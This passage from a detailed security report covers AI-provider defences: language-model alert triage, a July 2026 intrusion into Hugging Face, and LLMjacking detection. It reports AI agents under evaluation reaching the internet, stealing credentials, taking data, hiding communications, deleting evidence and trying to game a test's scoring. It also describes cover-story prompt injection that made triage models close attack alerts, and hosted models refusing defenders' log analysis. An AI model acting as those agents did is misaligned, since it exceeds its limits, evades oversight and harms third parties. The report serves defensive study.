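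Canale mainly measures whether an attack raises an alert, not how soon someone acts on it. Mandiant's median of 14 days covers the whole period before discovery, but across all industries, not AI providers in particular.

### Triage by language models

*Triage* means deciding which alerts deserve an analyst's time. *CORTEX* (2025) reports that large organisations often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and that estimates of how many are false range from 40% to nearly 99%. A language model can read an alert with the events behind it, search the logs for more evidence, and close the alert or pass it on. It can also combine scattered alerts into one account of an attack. In Elastic Security Labs' demonstration *Speeding APT Attack Confirmation with Attack Discovery, Workflows, and Agent Builder*, a model picked five of more than 30 alerts and joined them into a single incident. Hugging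 Face credits model-based triage with first flagging the July 2026 intrusion.

The model may wrongly close an alert about a real attack, and nobody may look at it again. Canale gave two Google models the alerts from joined signals. They cut false alarms from about 33 a day to three. But of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had found, the stronger model, Gemini 4, closed every alert for 12, and the cheaper model closed every alert for 17.

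Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, studied why models make this mistake. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an older model, 1,247 alerts from recorded company activity and tried five common ways of organising its investigation. With each, the model missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. It often treated an empty search as proof that nothing was wrong. With one method, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, and 30.3% when they found some. Asking the model to review its own work made the results worse. In one version, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

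The researchers then divided the work among several agents. One proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to send it to an analyst. This design missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

The test was easier than that result suggests. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A provider could have caught 98% of the attack alerts, with no false alarms, by forwarding every alert from those two rules. Only two alerts involved an intruder gaining higher privileges, so the test provides little evidence about stolen credentials in a cluster.

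Newer models have scored well in small tests. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports 97.1% accuracy for GPT-5 on one set of alerts, but the set had only 35 alerts, and the model missed one of the five that were real attacks.

Attackers can also write text that the model will read, such as a file name or the stated reason for a request. Canale had another model write such text and retry after each failure. Direct orders to ignore the alert rarely worked. Plausible cover stories worked better, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Gemini 4 closed 17% of the attacks it would otherwise have passed on, and the cheaper model closed 56% within eight attempts.

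Canale addresses this by limiting what the model may decide. Fixed rules send the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model may close the others only when it reports high confidence. In three simulated runs, this system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model's decisions caused none of the misses. In three new runs, it found 57%, and the model's decisions caused four of the misses. The system found 17% of attacks when tested on types that the rules had not been tuned for. Most of those attacks never produced an alert for the model to read.

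## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. This is one of the best-documented attacks on an AI service provider, because both companies published detailed accounts and outsiders found some of the files the models left behind. Most of the weaknesses were ordinary, and Wiz had found one of them at Hugging Face two years earlier.

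Hugging Face's main account of the intrusion is *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which skybrian quotes at length in the post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions, the first early on 9 July and the last on the afternoon of 13 July. The intruders were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half of those days. OpenAI adds in its technical report that the intruders ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets.

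The 17,600 actions include some that the intruders took outside Hugging Face's machines. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, about 4,900 date from 9 and 10 July, when the intruders were setting up a base on a stranger's unprotected server and looking for ways in. Another 7,677, or 44% of the total, took place on Saturday 11 July. The total excludes any actions the investigators could not recover.

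### How a dataset became a way in

Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets so that people can preview the first rows and search the contents on its website. Anyone who uploads a dataset can therefore influence what the processing workers read. The intruders exploited two weaknesses in the program that loads datasets.

The first weakness let the intruders read files on the worker. HDF5, a format for large collections of data, lets a file specify that its raw data is stored somewhere else. The intruders uploaded a dataset that pointed to files on the worker, which opened them and returned their contents as if they were rows of the dataset. This exposed the worker's source code and environment variables, including production credentials, before any of the intruders' code had run.

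Hugging Face checked where a dataset's data came from. Hatagale explains in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that a list of permitted web addresses had blocked an earlier attempt to make a worker contact the metadata service. But the list applied only to network addresses, so it did not cover files on the worker's own disk.

The second weakness let the intruders run code. Some files that describe a dataset can contain templates, which are text with expressions that the software evaluates as it reads them. Hugging Face's loader placed no limits on these expressions, so someone could put a program where the loader expected a number. A worker first ran the intruders' code on 11 July, the same day as the first file disclosure.

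A scanner that looks for dangerous functions in pickle files would have found nothing in these datasets. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that companies give dataset pipelines almost no security scrutiny because they treat them as routine infrastructure.

A loader can refuse references that lead outside the dataset and treat every field as plain text. That closes these two paths, but data formats have many other features, and one of them may have a similar flaw. Workers should therefore hold no valuable credentials. At Hugging Face, even a flaw that could only read files exposed production keys.

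### From one worker to several clusters

The intruders went from running code in one worker to having administrator access in several clusters in under 13 hours. They relied mostly on valid credentials and overly permissive roles.

Code on the worker could get the node's credentials from the metadata service. Wiz had reported this gap, and Hugging Face had said it fixed the problem in 2024, but the fix evidently did not cover every cluster. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked access to the metadata service for all pods in the affected cluster only after the July intrusion.

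The intruders next exploited the access role of a storage driver, a program that connects containers to disks. Hatagale reports that this role could create pods anywhere in the cluster and that no admission rule blocked privileged pods. The intruders created a pod with access to the host's files and gained full control of the node. They then spread to eleven nodes with software that restarted itself, so deleting their pods would not have removed them.

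One secret stored in the cluster contained 136 keys. They included a key to the company's private network (VPN) and a credential for the tool that manages access to its clusters. Hugging Face had used the same credential for several clusters and had mistakenly given it full administrator rights. The intruders used this credential to gain control of two clusters within one second. They also found a signing key, which let them issue their own valid identity tokens.

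The two companies describe the extent of this access slightly differently. OpenAI's summary mentions administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another, while the accounts based on Hugging Face's timeline describe administrator rights in several clusters. Either way, the intruders had far more access than a program for previewing datasets should make possible.

They used the VPN key to bypass network restrictions on Hugging Face's code repositories and downloaded four private ones. They also had credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that they searched Hugging Face's Slack messages for information about the evaluation.

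Hugging Face found that the only customer content the intruders had accessed was in five datasets of solutions to security tests. They also read records of search queries, but network logs ruled out a bulk copy of the database that held those records. Some of the customer content left the company. OpenAI describes a 16 MB private archive that the intruders encrypted, split into five parts and uploaded to a public dataset, and a 731 MB file that they downloaded from a user's account.

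### An alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face said in its first notice that its language-model triage flagged the compromise by connecting several signals. This was a success for a method that has had mixed results in tests.

But the alert did not bring a quick response. Hatagale, writing for the security company SecureLayer7, says the system recognised a coherent attack but did not rate the alert as critical, so it did not page the on-call staff. noze instead reports that the security tools produced signals but nothing connected them during the attack.

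Hatagale's version fits better with what Hugging Face wrote. In its first notice, Hugging Face credited the connection between signals. The busiest day of the attack was a Saturday, and the repairs listed in the notice include a change to ensure that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

According to noze, the intruders created a privileged pod at 19:53 on 11 July and used the shared credential to gain administrator rights over several clusters at 22:43. If responders had been paged when the pod was created, they would have had almost three hours to cut off the worker before the most damaging step. A single event like this could justify a page on its own, because a dataset worker has almost no innocent reason to create a privileged pod.

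Hugging Face found the intruders in about two and a half days, which is fast compared with Mandiant's median of 14 days. But an intruder who needs 13 hours to gain control can do most of the damage long before even a fast defender detects them.

### Marks of an automated intruder

According to Hugging Face, most of the 17,600 actions achieved nothing. Hatagale counts 56 that sent data out, about 0.3%. The intruders tried many paths at once, replaced the ones that failed and often returned to earlier leads, whereas a careful human intruder avoids failed attempts because each one may raise an alarm.

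The intruders also worked from a series of short-lived machines. Each started with nothing, and the software rebuilt its tools and resumed contact every time. The intruders communicated through more than 100 disposable addresses on a public service, text-sharing sites, and datasets on Hugging Face itself. Blocking one channel only moved the traffic to another. Some compromised workers checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. That regularity suggests a program, but many harmless programs check for work in the same way.

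Speed is a weak sign of an intrusion on a platform whose own workers run all day. Even on 11 July, the recovered actions averaged one every 11 seconds, which would be hard for a person to sustain but is slow for the platform. Hatagale recommends alerts for activity faster than a human could sustain, but on a dataset worker such an alert would fire constantly.

A better sign may be the variety of requests that the cluster refuses from one identity. Ordinary software usually makes the same few requests, and its owner fixes it if the cluster keeps refusing them.

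Other signs became clear only during the investigation. In an article for the training organisation SANS, Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the case published by the Cloud Security Alliance, describes logs full of the agents' commentary to themselves and benchmark code that looked like rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). Hatagale reports that the agents sent every destructive request to the cloud account in a test mode, which shows whether a request would be allowed without carrying it out, so a defender who looked only for damage would have missed these requests.

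Lee's post-mortem recommends decoy credentials, accounts and clusters that no legitimate program has any reason to touch. The early probing at Hugging Face produced signals that were each too weak to bring in a person. Using a decoy credential is a strong signal by itself, and an agent that tries everything it finds is likely to use one. The idea is sensible, but the July case does not test it. A decoy password also has to be placed where an intruder will look, and staff must know to leave it alone.

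Hatagale also suggests replaying the recorded attack against a company's monitoring and noting which action first raises an alert. A provider could then measure how quickly it detects the attack in actions as well as hours. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* includes a public replay covering all 17,613 actions, but it shows only representative commands and hides sensitive details. A security team would have to supply the missing commands and details. It would also have to run its normal workload alongside the replay to see how many false alarms the same rules produce.

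### Reconstructing the attack

Much of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face. While stopping the intrusion, the company retrieved some of the agents' logs from the server they had used as a base. Investigators matched these with records from Hugging Face's workers and clusters. Few victims obtain an intruder's logs, and the reconstruction would have been much less detailed without the ones retrieved here.

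Hugging Face had too much material to read by hand, so it had language models go through it. The models put the events in order, identified the credentials involved and tried to separate real effects from noise. The company says this took hours rather than the usual days.

The agents had compressed, split and encrypted much of what they sent. A plain text search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. The investigators found the rest after working out the scheme and recovering its key, which the agents had left in their own logs. A team that relied on the first search would not have known to replace the other three-quarters.

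The investigators deciphered most, but not all, of the material. A language model can also misread a log, particularly one that contains another model's invented explanations. Checking the models' findings against Hugging Face's platform records reduced that risk for events on the company's systems, but not for everything that happened elsewhere.

### Refusals by hosted models

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, which run on their makers' servers. The makers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and working exploits. Both noze and Hatagale identify the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

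The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* places the refusals in a longer dispute, in which security researchers had already complained that Anthropic's safeguards prevented legitimate defensive work. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the case the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models hurts defenders. An attacker can use a downloaded model without restrictions or spend weeks rewording requests until a model helps, but a company under attack doesn't have that much time.

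There is still a good case for the refusals. Working out what an exploit does helps people repair the damage, but it also helps them copy the attack, and the text of a request doesn't reveal which the sender intends. If a model helped anyone who claimed to be responding to an incident, attackers would soon make the same claim. The logs also contained live credentials, so a request to analyse them looks much like an attacker's request to sort through stolen credentials.

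The intrusion itself is a reason for some restrictions. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. The company says the filters it runs for ordinary customers would have flagged the models' answers in that evaluation as unsafe. OpenAI is judging its own product here, but if it is right, the kind of filter that hindered the investigation could also have prevented the attack. Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

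One compromise is to vet customers in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already limited their strongest hacking models to vetted organisations, through Trusted Access for Cyber and Project Glasswing. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the intrusion, too late to help in the first days of the investigation. A provider that expects to need access should apply before an incident. Lee doubts that this is enough and argues that responders need a model they have already tested on their own machines.

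Running a model in-house also keeps sensitive data private, which is useful even when hosted models don't refuse requests. Hugging Face points out that no stolen credentials or attack data left its systems when it used GLM-5.2. Its earlier requests to hosted models had presumably sent some of that material to outside companies. The main drawback is the hardware required. Hugging Face has plenty of GPUs and used a compressed version of the model, but a small provider might have to rent machines during an attack, perhaps through an account that the intruder can also reach.

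### Repairs

Hugging Face closed the two paths that datasets had used and removed the intruders from the affected clusters. It rebuilt the compromised nodes, tightened its admission rules and changed its alerts so that serious ones page someone quickly. It also brought in outside investigators, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised all users to replace their access tokens and check their recent account activity.

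The company revoked the credentials that the intruders had touched and began replacing others as a precaution. Some outside evidence suggests that this worked. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. In September, Swarm traces found more of Hugging Face's keys in public, and the company confirmed that it had revoked them in July.

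Revoking the tokens that the intruders had issued with the stolen signing key would not stop them from making new ones, so a company in this position has to replace the key. Every service that relied on the old key then has to accept the new one. Hatagale recommends keeping such keys in hardware or a managed service that signs tokens but never reveals the key.

According to Lee, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because investigators could not reliably distinguish leftover benchmark code from real rootkits. Rebuilding is expensive, but it doesn't require anyone to understand every file an intruder left behind. It works only if the copies are actually clean and the credentials on the rebuilt machines are new.

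### Controls that held and controls that were missing

The table combines the accounts by OpenAI, Hatagale and noze.

| Control | State during the intrusion | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account permissions | Held | Refused every real change the agents attempted |
| Cluster permissions for a node's identity | Held in at least one case | Let an agent look at its own node but refused wider lists and secrets |
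| Permitted web addresses for datasets | Held, then bypassed | Blocked the metadata service but did not cover local files |
| Network limits on code repositories | Held, then bypassed | Failed once the agents had VPN keys |
| Metadata service restriction | Missing in the affected cluster | Gave code on a worker the node's credentials |
| Rules against privileged pods | Missing | Let the agents take over nodes |
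| Separate credentials for each cluster | Missing | Let one stolen credential open several clusters |
| Workers without valuable credentials | Missing | Turned a file-reading flaw into a theft of production keys |
| Protected signing key | Missing | Let the agents issue valid identity tokens |
| Paging for serious alerts | Failed | Delayed the response |

The permissions that held up blocked anything they did not explicitly allow. Hatagale considers such limits on what an account may do the decisive defence, because the models' own safeguards were off. The case supports this view, although SecureLayer7 has a commercial interest in it, as it sells tests of these limits.

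When the agents were denied access, they often tried another route. One agent had a node's credentials, but the cluster did not let it read any secrets. Another agent used the worker's own identity and read the secret that led to the shared administrator credential. When agents make so many attempts, restricting one identity protects a secret only if every other identity they can reach is also restricted.

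### How the public account changed

Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action. The company described the malicious dataset, the stolen credentials and the automated intruder, and acknowledged that it did not know which model was involved or whether customer data was affected. This gave users enough information to start replacing their tokens. Hugging Face was less open about its response. It reported that AI had detected the attack, but readers had to infer from the list of repairs that nobody had been paged.

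OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the intrusion. Hugging Face had not identified them, and OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after an alert on its own systems. The models were linked to the intrusion because both companies' investigations found the same stolen credentials, OpenAI server address and outside account.

The timeline of 27 July corrected the first notice's description of two ways of running code. Elastic explains that the timeline separated the disclosure of files from the later execution of code. This matters to other providers because a worker that never runs code from a dataset could still have the file disclosure weakness. The timeline also settled the question of customer content by giving a figure of five datasets.

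Hugging Face's summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, describes a single agent trying to cheat on a test by finding its solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, later examined OpenAI's records and found that about 700 agents had taken part. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, more than to copy answers. The number of agents is the more useful correction for defenders because it helps explain how so many attempts could run in parallel and build on one another.

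More evidence was publicly available. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on two Hugging Face repositories that the agents had used for storage. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, HiddenLayer's automatic monitoring had listed 544 objects there and retrieved 510, including largely intact stolen files. On 25 September, Swarm traces published more than 80,000 pieces of attack code, reassembled from links that had been public for over two months. Hugging Face had not known about that list of links, although it said the contents duplicated material it already had.

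Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* praises both companies for publishing far more than most victims do. The praise is fair, because Hugging Face admitted mistakes that outsiders could not have discovered, and other providers can check their own systems for the same mistakes. But much of the later detail came from OpenAI and independent researchers, so customers who read only the first notice had an incomplete account.

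### What "no evidence of tampering" covers

In its first notice, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It made a stronger claim about its own software, which it said it had "verified clean." According to noze, the published containers and packages matched their expected hashes. This is good evidence that they were not altered, as long as the intruders could not also change the expected hashes.

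For the public repositories, the claim depends on how thoroughly the company searched and what its records could show. Each repository's history helps, but a change made with a user's credential would appear there as that user's work. OpenAI reports that an agent had found 14 exposed user credentials with permission to change content. The advice to review recent account activity was therefore important, because often only the user can recognise a false entry. Swarm traces reports that the agents also tried to delete evidence of their work.

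The statement covered only changes to public content, not copying. OpenAI's later report says an agent opened a draft request to merge a change into one of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The request started the company's automatic build system and ran a small test program. Someone or something then closed the request and deleted the branch, and the change never reached a release. But noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches. The two accounts are compatible if the review counted only what remained in the repositories, but a reader of the July timeline could have concluded that no such change had been made.

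Lee's summary that no user data was taken, which he attributes to Hugging Face, is too strong for the same reason. The archive and the file from a user's account were private, and both left the company. Network logs can rule out a very large transfer, but a few rows or a password are too small to notice in them.

The evidence suggests that the intruders are unlikely to have made lasting changes to Hugging Face's released software. It gives less assurance that any particular public model is unaltered, and none that the information the intruders read has stayed secret. A customer who stored a password or key in a private repository there in July 2026 would be wise to replace it, even without a warning from the company.

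## Detecting stolen keys and hijacked model access

The intruders at Hugging Face used stolen credentials to get into the company's internal systems. In LLMjacking, a thief needs only a customer's key. The provider handles the thief's requests like any others and bills the customer for them.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant, describes several such thefts. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that charges passed $100,000 in a day in some cases and reached $1 million before the thieves lost access. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* reports that Jamie Collier, of the same Google team, said the team had seen only a few incidents at the start of 2026 but that a criminal economy was now emerging. Google's figures come from cases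 that Mandiant handled, so they show how expensive a theft can get but not how common thefts are.

### From leaked key to resold access

Keys often leak through carelessness, as when an engineer publishes code with a key in it or leaves the key in a storage folder that anyone can read. In the incidents Google studied, though, the thief most often had a stolen cloud credential, such as a program's long-term key or a token from someone's active login session. These credentials can give access to storage and databases as well as models. One intruder went on to search the victim's data tables for passwords.

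Next, the thief finds out what the key permits. One group tested keys from public code with requests too small to set off its victims' alerts. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), the Sysdig article that named the practice, described a script that could check credentials for ten AI services, including Bedrock, Vertex AI and OpenAI. The script established which models a credential could call, how heavily it could use them and, where possible, whether the owner logged prompts, all without sending the models any real questions.

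The thief can often switch on models that are disabled. In 2024 cloud companies required customers to request access to each model but usually granted it quickly, so Brucato called the requirement a speed bump rather than a security measure. In several of the 2026 incidents, the victims had never activated the AI services that the intruders used. A company can get a huge bill this way for a product that none of its staff monitors.

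Many thieves then sell the access. Google uses the term "LLM Mixer" for a service that pools stolen keys and passes its subscribers' requests through them. One mixer, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the best models, whereas a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI lab blocks the account.

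Some resellers don't need a stolen key. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign in which attackers searched the internet for model servers that didn't require a login, then sold access to them at 40 to 60% below the normal price. Decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. The exposed servers belong to companies that run their own models, and these companies can fix the problem by requiring a login.

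Pooling stolen keys makes thefts harder to detect, because spreading the traffic over many keys keeps each victim's bill low enough to avoid suspicion. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* reported in 2025 that one resale service held 55 keys for DeepSeek's models alone. Jet Night instead used up its victims' accounts quickly, so a company has to prepare for both patterns.

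### Traces in the audit logs

On Bedrock, most of these steps appear in CloudTrail, the log of requests to an AWS account. The last column gives examples of harmless causes.

| What the thief does | Trace in CloudTrail | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the key | Model calls that end in an error | A developer's mistake |
| Looks around | Requests to list models or read the logging settings | A new developer or an inventory tool |
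| Switches models on | Acceptance of a model's terms, or a request for a higher quota | A new project |
| Uses the models | Many calls, or calls to unfamiliar models or regions | A product launch |
| Hides or keeps access | Changes to logging, new users, new keys | Routine administration |

The type of error matters in the first row. The script Brucato studied sent deliberately invalid requests. Bedrock returned a permission error if the key had no access to the model, and an invalid-request error if it did, so the thief could check the key without running the model. Sysdig's rule alerts on the invalid-request error. Developers also send invalid requests by accident, so the alert is stronger evidence of theft when the key has never called a model before.

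AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in Amazon's catalogue of attack techniques, also lists requests for a higher quota as a warning sign. A quota limits how much a customer can use a model per minute, and a thief who wants to sell access soon reaches it. AWS also warns against filtering read-only events out of CloudTrail logs, which many security teams do to reduce log volume. CloudTrail classes a call to a model as read-only because it changes nothing in the account, so the filter hides every call the thief makes.

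Investigators can also look in the wrong region (a geographical group of data centres). CloudTrail's built-in history covers 90 days and shows one region at a time, so staff at a company that works only in Europe may never open the history for a region in the United States. AWS recommends keeping a separate, permanent record that covers several regions.

Google Cloud and Azure each split the same evidence between two kinds of log. Google's Admin Activity log is always on and shows when someone enables an AI service or creates a service account, which is an identity for a program. Model calls go in the Data Access log, which customers usually have to turn on. Azure's activity log records new model deployments and requests to display a service's keys, but model calls appear in resource logs, which the customer has to set up. On either platform, if model calls aren't being logged, a thief who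 uses a working key to call a model that is already running may show up only in usage figures and the bill.

The administrative logs are still useful, because thieves often make changes that these logs record. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on a group that tried to create more API keys and enable services in its victims' projects. Another intruder kept creating service accounts and deleting them soon afterwards to get around rate limits, which ordinary software seldom does. The intruder also checked the billing page to see how much the victim owed.

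### Elastic's rule for long-term keys

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026), a rule released in June, raises an alert when a long-term access key is used to list the available models and then to call one successfully within 15 minutes. The rule runs every ten minutes and searches the last half hour of CloudTrail records, so it can find a sequence that began before the previous run.

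The sequence is unusual because finished products rarely use a long-term key or list the available models. They normally run under a role, which gives them credentials that expire within hours, and their developers have already chosen a model. A thief with a newly stolen key doesn't know which models the account offers, and long-term keys are the most worth stealing because they work until someone revokes them.

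Elastic names one harmless cause, a developer trying Bedrock for the first time with a long-term key. Another is probably a chat program that lists the models to fill a menu and then calls the one its user picks. In each case the same cause produces both events, so the second adds little evidence of theft. Elastic rates the rule as low-noise but gives no measurements. Almost every alert is worth a phone call at a company that has moved all its programs to roles, but a company that gives every developer a long-term key will get an alert for many new developers.

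The rule misses several kinds of theft:

- The thief has temporary credentials. The rule matches only the prefix that Amazon puts on long-term access keys.
- The thief lists the models with one key and calls them with another.
- More than 15 minutes pass between the two steps.
- The thief already knows which model to try and never asks for the list.
- The key may call models but not list them. The request for the list then fails, and the rule counts only successful requests.

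The last two gaps matter most for the script that Brucato described. Its test calls were deliberately invalid, so they failed and could not count as the second step, and it could test a model without listing any. Sysdig's rule for errors covers these failed calls, so the two rules complement each other. Neither helps with a key that a customer got directly from an AI lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic, because calls with that key never pass through Amazon's cloud.

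Elastic publishes the rule in full, and a thief who reads it can avoid triggering it by waiting 16 minutes. The rule will mostly catch people who use standard tools without much thought. When it fires, Elastic advises the analyst to find the key's owner, compare the network address and software with what that person normally uses, and check whether a burst of calls followed. If theft seems likely, the analyst should disable the key at once and check whether it was used in other Amazon services.

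### Calls made with a Bedrock API key

Amazon also issues Bedrock API keys, a simpler credential intended for calling models. In CloudTrail, all requests made with these keys have the field callWithBearerToken set to true, so a company can separate them from other calls. If the company has never issued such a key, even one of these requests is a strong sign of trouble.

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action* uses the field to detect actions unrelated to calling a model. It raises an alert when a Bedrock API key deletes a custom model or a guardrail (a filter on what the model may receive or produce), or changes the logging of prompts. The rule sensibly includes failed attempts, since a refused attempt to delete a log is almost as suspicious as a successful one. The main harmless cause of alerts is a company's own automation. An administrator who uses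 an API key to turn logging on could also trigger one, because the rule covers that request too.

According to Elastic, the permissions that Amazon attaches to the user account behind an API key allow these destructive actions. These permissions are too broad for a credential meant for calling models. The thief may also create ordinary access keys for that account, which can still work after the API key is revoked, so Elastic tells responders to search for those keys and revoke them too.

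A thief may check whether prompts are being logged without changing the logging settings. Sysdig saw this in 2024 and 2025. Elastic's API-key rule doesn't cover this check, but it is worth detecting because few programs need to read these settings and the check usually comes before the expensive calls begin.

### The intrusion of November 2025

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that would have tested all these rules. On November 28, 2025, an intruder found a company's Amazon keys in public storage that held data for its AI models. The keys belonged to a user that the company had probably created to automate work on Bedrock. This user could read settings across much of the account and change the code of small programs that Amazon runs on demand.

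One of those programs had administrator rights, and the intruder changed its code to make it issue new keys for an administrator. This took eight minutes from the theft of the first key, less than the interval between two runs of Elastic's rule. Brucato and Clark believe the intruder used a language model throughout, because the code was thorough, appeared very quickly and referred to a GitHub page that doesn't exist.

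The intruder eventually acted through 19 identities: five user accounts and 14 sessions under six roles. Four of the accounts already existed, and the intruder created the fifth as a backdoor. A tool also changed the intruder's network address with each request. Rules that track a single key or address would have detected only fragments of the attack. Linking the identities, as Canale's graph method does, would have helped more.

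In the Bedrock stage, the intruder followed the usual order, listing the models, checking that prompt logging was off and then calling nine models, accepting the terms of some of them on the company's behalf. It is unclear whether Elastic's later rule would have fired, because that depends on whether one long-term key both listed and called the models. A simpler signal was available in the calls to models that nobody in the account uses. Brucato and Clark consider such calls a red flag, and the signal applies whichever identity makes them.

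The intruder also rented a machine with eight GPUs, but shut it down after five minutes. A setup script for such machines would have opened a remote-access page that worked without Amazon credentials. Another file contained a plan for a public web address that would issue new Bedrock credentials to anyone who visited it. The company cut off the intruder's access before the address was set up. In an account with such backdoors, revoking the stolen key would not end the theft.

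Even so, eight minutes is not typical. Sysdig chose to publish this case partly because it was so fast, and the company sells products that detect such intrusions. The speed also depended on careless permissions, which let the intruder go from an ordinary user to an administrator in one step.

### The cost of a late alert

Sysdig's much-quoted figure of $46,000 a day comes from Brucato's 2024 article. Claude 2, by then an older Anthropic model, cost $0.008 for each 1,000 tokens it read and $0.024 for each 1,000 it wrote, an average of $0.016. Bedrock let a customer process up to 500,000 tokens a minute in each region. Brucato assumed that a thief would use the whole quota in four regions:

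500,000 tokens a minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens = $8 a minute in each region

$8 × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

This is a worst-case estimate that assumes the thief never pauses and the model takes in as much text as it generates. But it proved too low for newer models. CyberInsider reported that Sysdig's later work in 2024 found the cost could exceed $100,000 a day with Claude 3 Opus, and by 2026 Google had seen real charges of that size.

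A thief who runs up $46,080 a day in charges costs the victim $32 a minute. If an alert leads someone to disable the key after ten minutes, the loss is $320. A budget alert that arrives the next day may come after $46,080 of charges. At $100,000 a day, the loss would be about $690 after ten minutes and $100,000 after a day.

Costs may have risen far faster in the Jet Night case. Help Net Security reports that someone supplying the service made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, gives the two figures separately, so the bill may have built up over a longer period. If it all came from those eight hours, every ten minutes cost about $20,000. At that rate, no analyst could have responded fast enough to keep the loss small, and only a limit set in advance would have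 worked.

### Three weeks without an alarm

In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and METR did not notice for weeks. One of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine behind a login page, but a flaw in the software, which an AI tool had written, silently switched the login off. The attacker found the site, probably by searching lists of newly registered web addresses, and asked one of the agents for its API key (METR, 2026).

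Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of a model developer's services, or nearly $29,000 a day on average. METR lost no money, because the developer had given it free credits, but this was also one reason METR didn't notice the attacker's usage. METR had no bill to check and no budget to run out, and at the time it could not set a spending limit on the key.

METR gives two other reasons. Its staff run very large experiments, so heavy use and strange error messages seemed normal. Its dashboard also didn't show all users when requests exceeded the permitted rate. An alert based on total volume would have worked poorly because the thief's traffic could have been hard to distinguish from the experiments. Comparing usage with a list of planned experiments might have worked better.

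Once METR realised that the increase was not part of an evaluation, it revoked the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the machine and had its outside security consultant check its findings. It now reviews applications before researchers make them public and has tightened its rules on putting its credentials on personal machines. It also added spending alerts to keys where the provider allows them, set up monitoring for unusual key use and removed noisy alerts. These steps address the causes METR identified, but it cannot yet show that they would catch the next theft sooner.

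In METR's account, METR recognised the theft and then told the model developer. Yet a provider has evidence that no single customer has. If one network address uses the keys of 55 unrelated customers, the provider can see the pattern even when each customer's usage looks normal. Legitimate services that route requests for many companies produce the same pattern, so the provider has to know who they are, and a reseller can spread its traffic over many addresses. The free replacements that sellers offer suggest that AI labs do block some stolen accounts. (Accounts that attackers open themselves to copy a model need different signals, because they have no victim to complain.)

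### Short-lived credentials and narrow permissions

A stolen credential that expires after an hour limits the loss to $1,920 at Sysdig's rate, unless the thief can renew it. Elastic therefore recommends moving all Bedrock programs to roles, and IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS publish guidance on time-limited keys. Developers have to change how each program logs in. Short lifetimes did not stop the intruder of November 2025, who could start a new session under a role whenever an old one expired.

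That intruder depended on excessive permissions. The first stolen key allowed them to change the code of a program with administrator rights. Without that permission, they might have been able to call only the models available to the user whose key was stolen. Brucato and Clark recommend giving permission to change code only to the accounts that deploy it, and only for specific programs.

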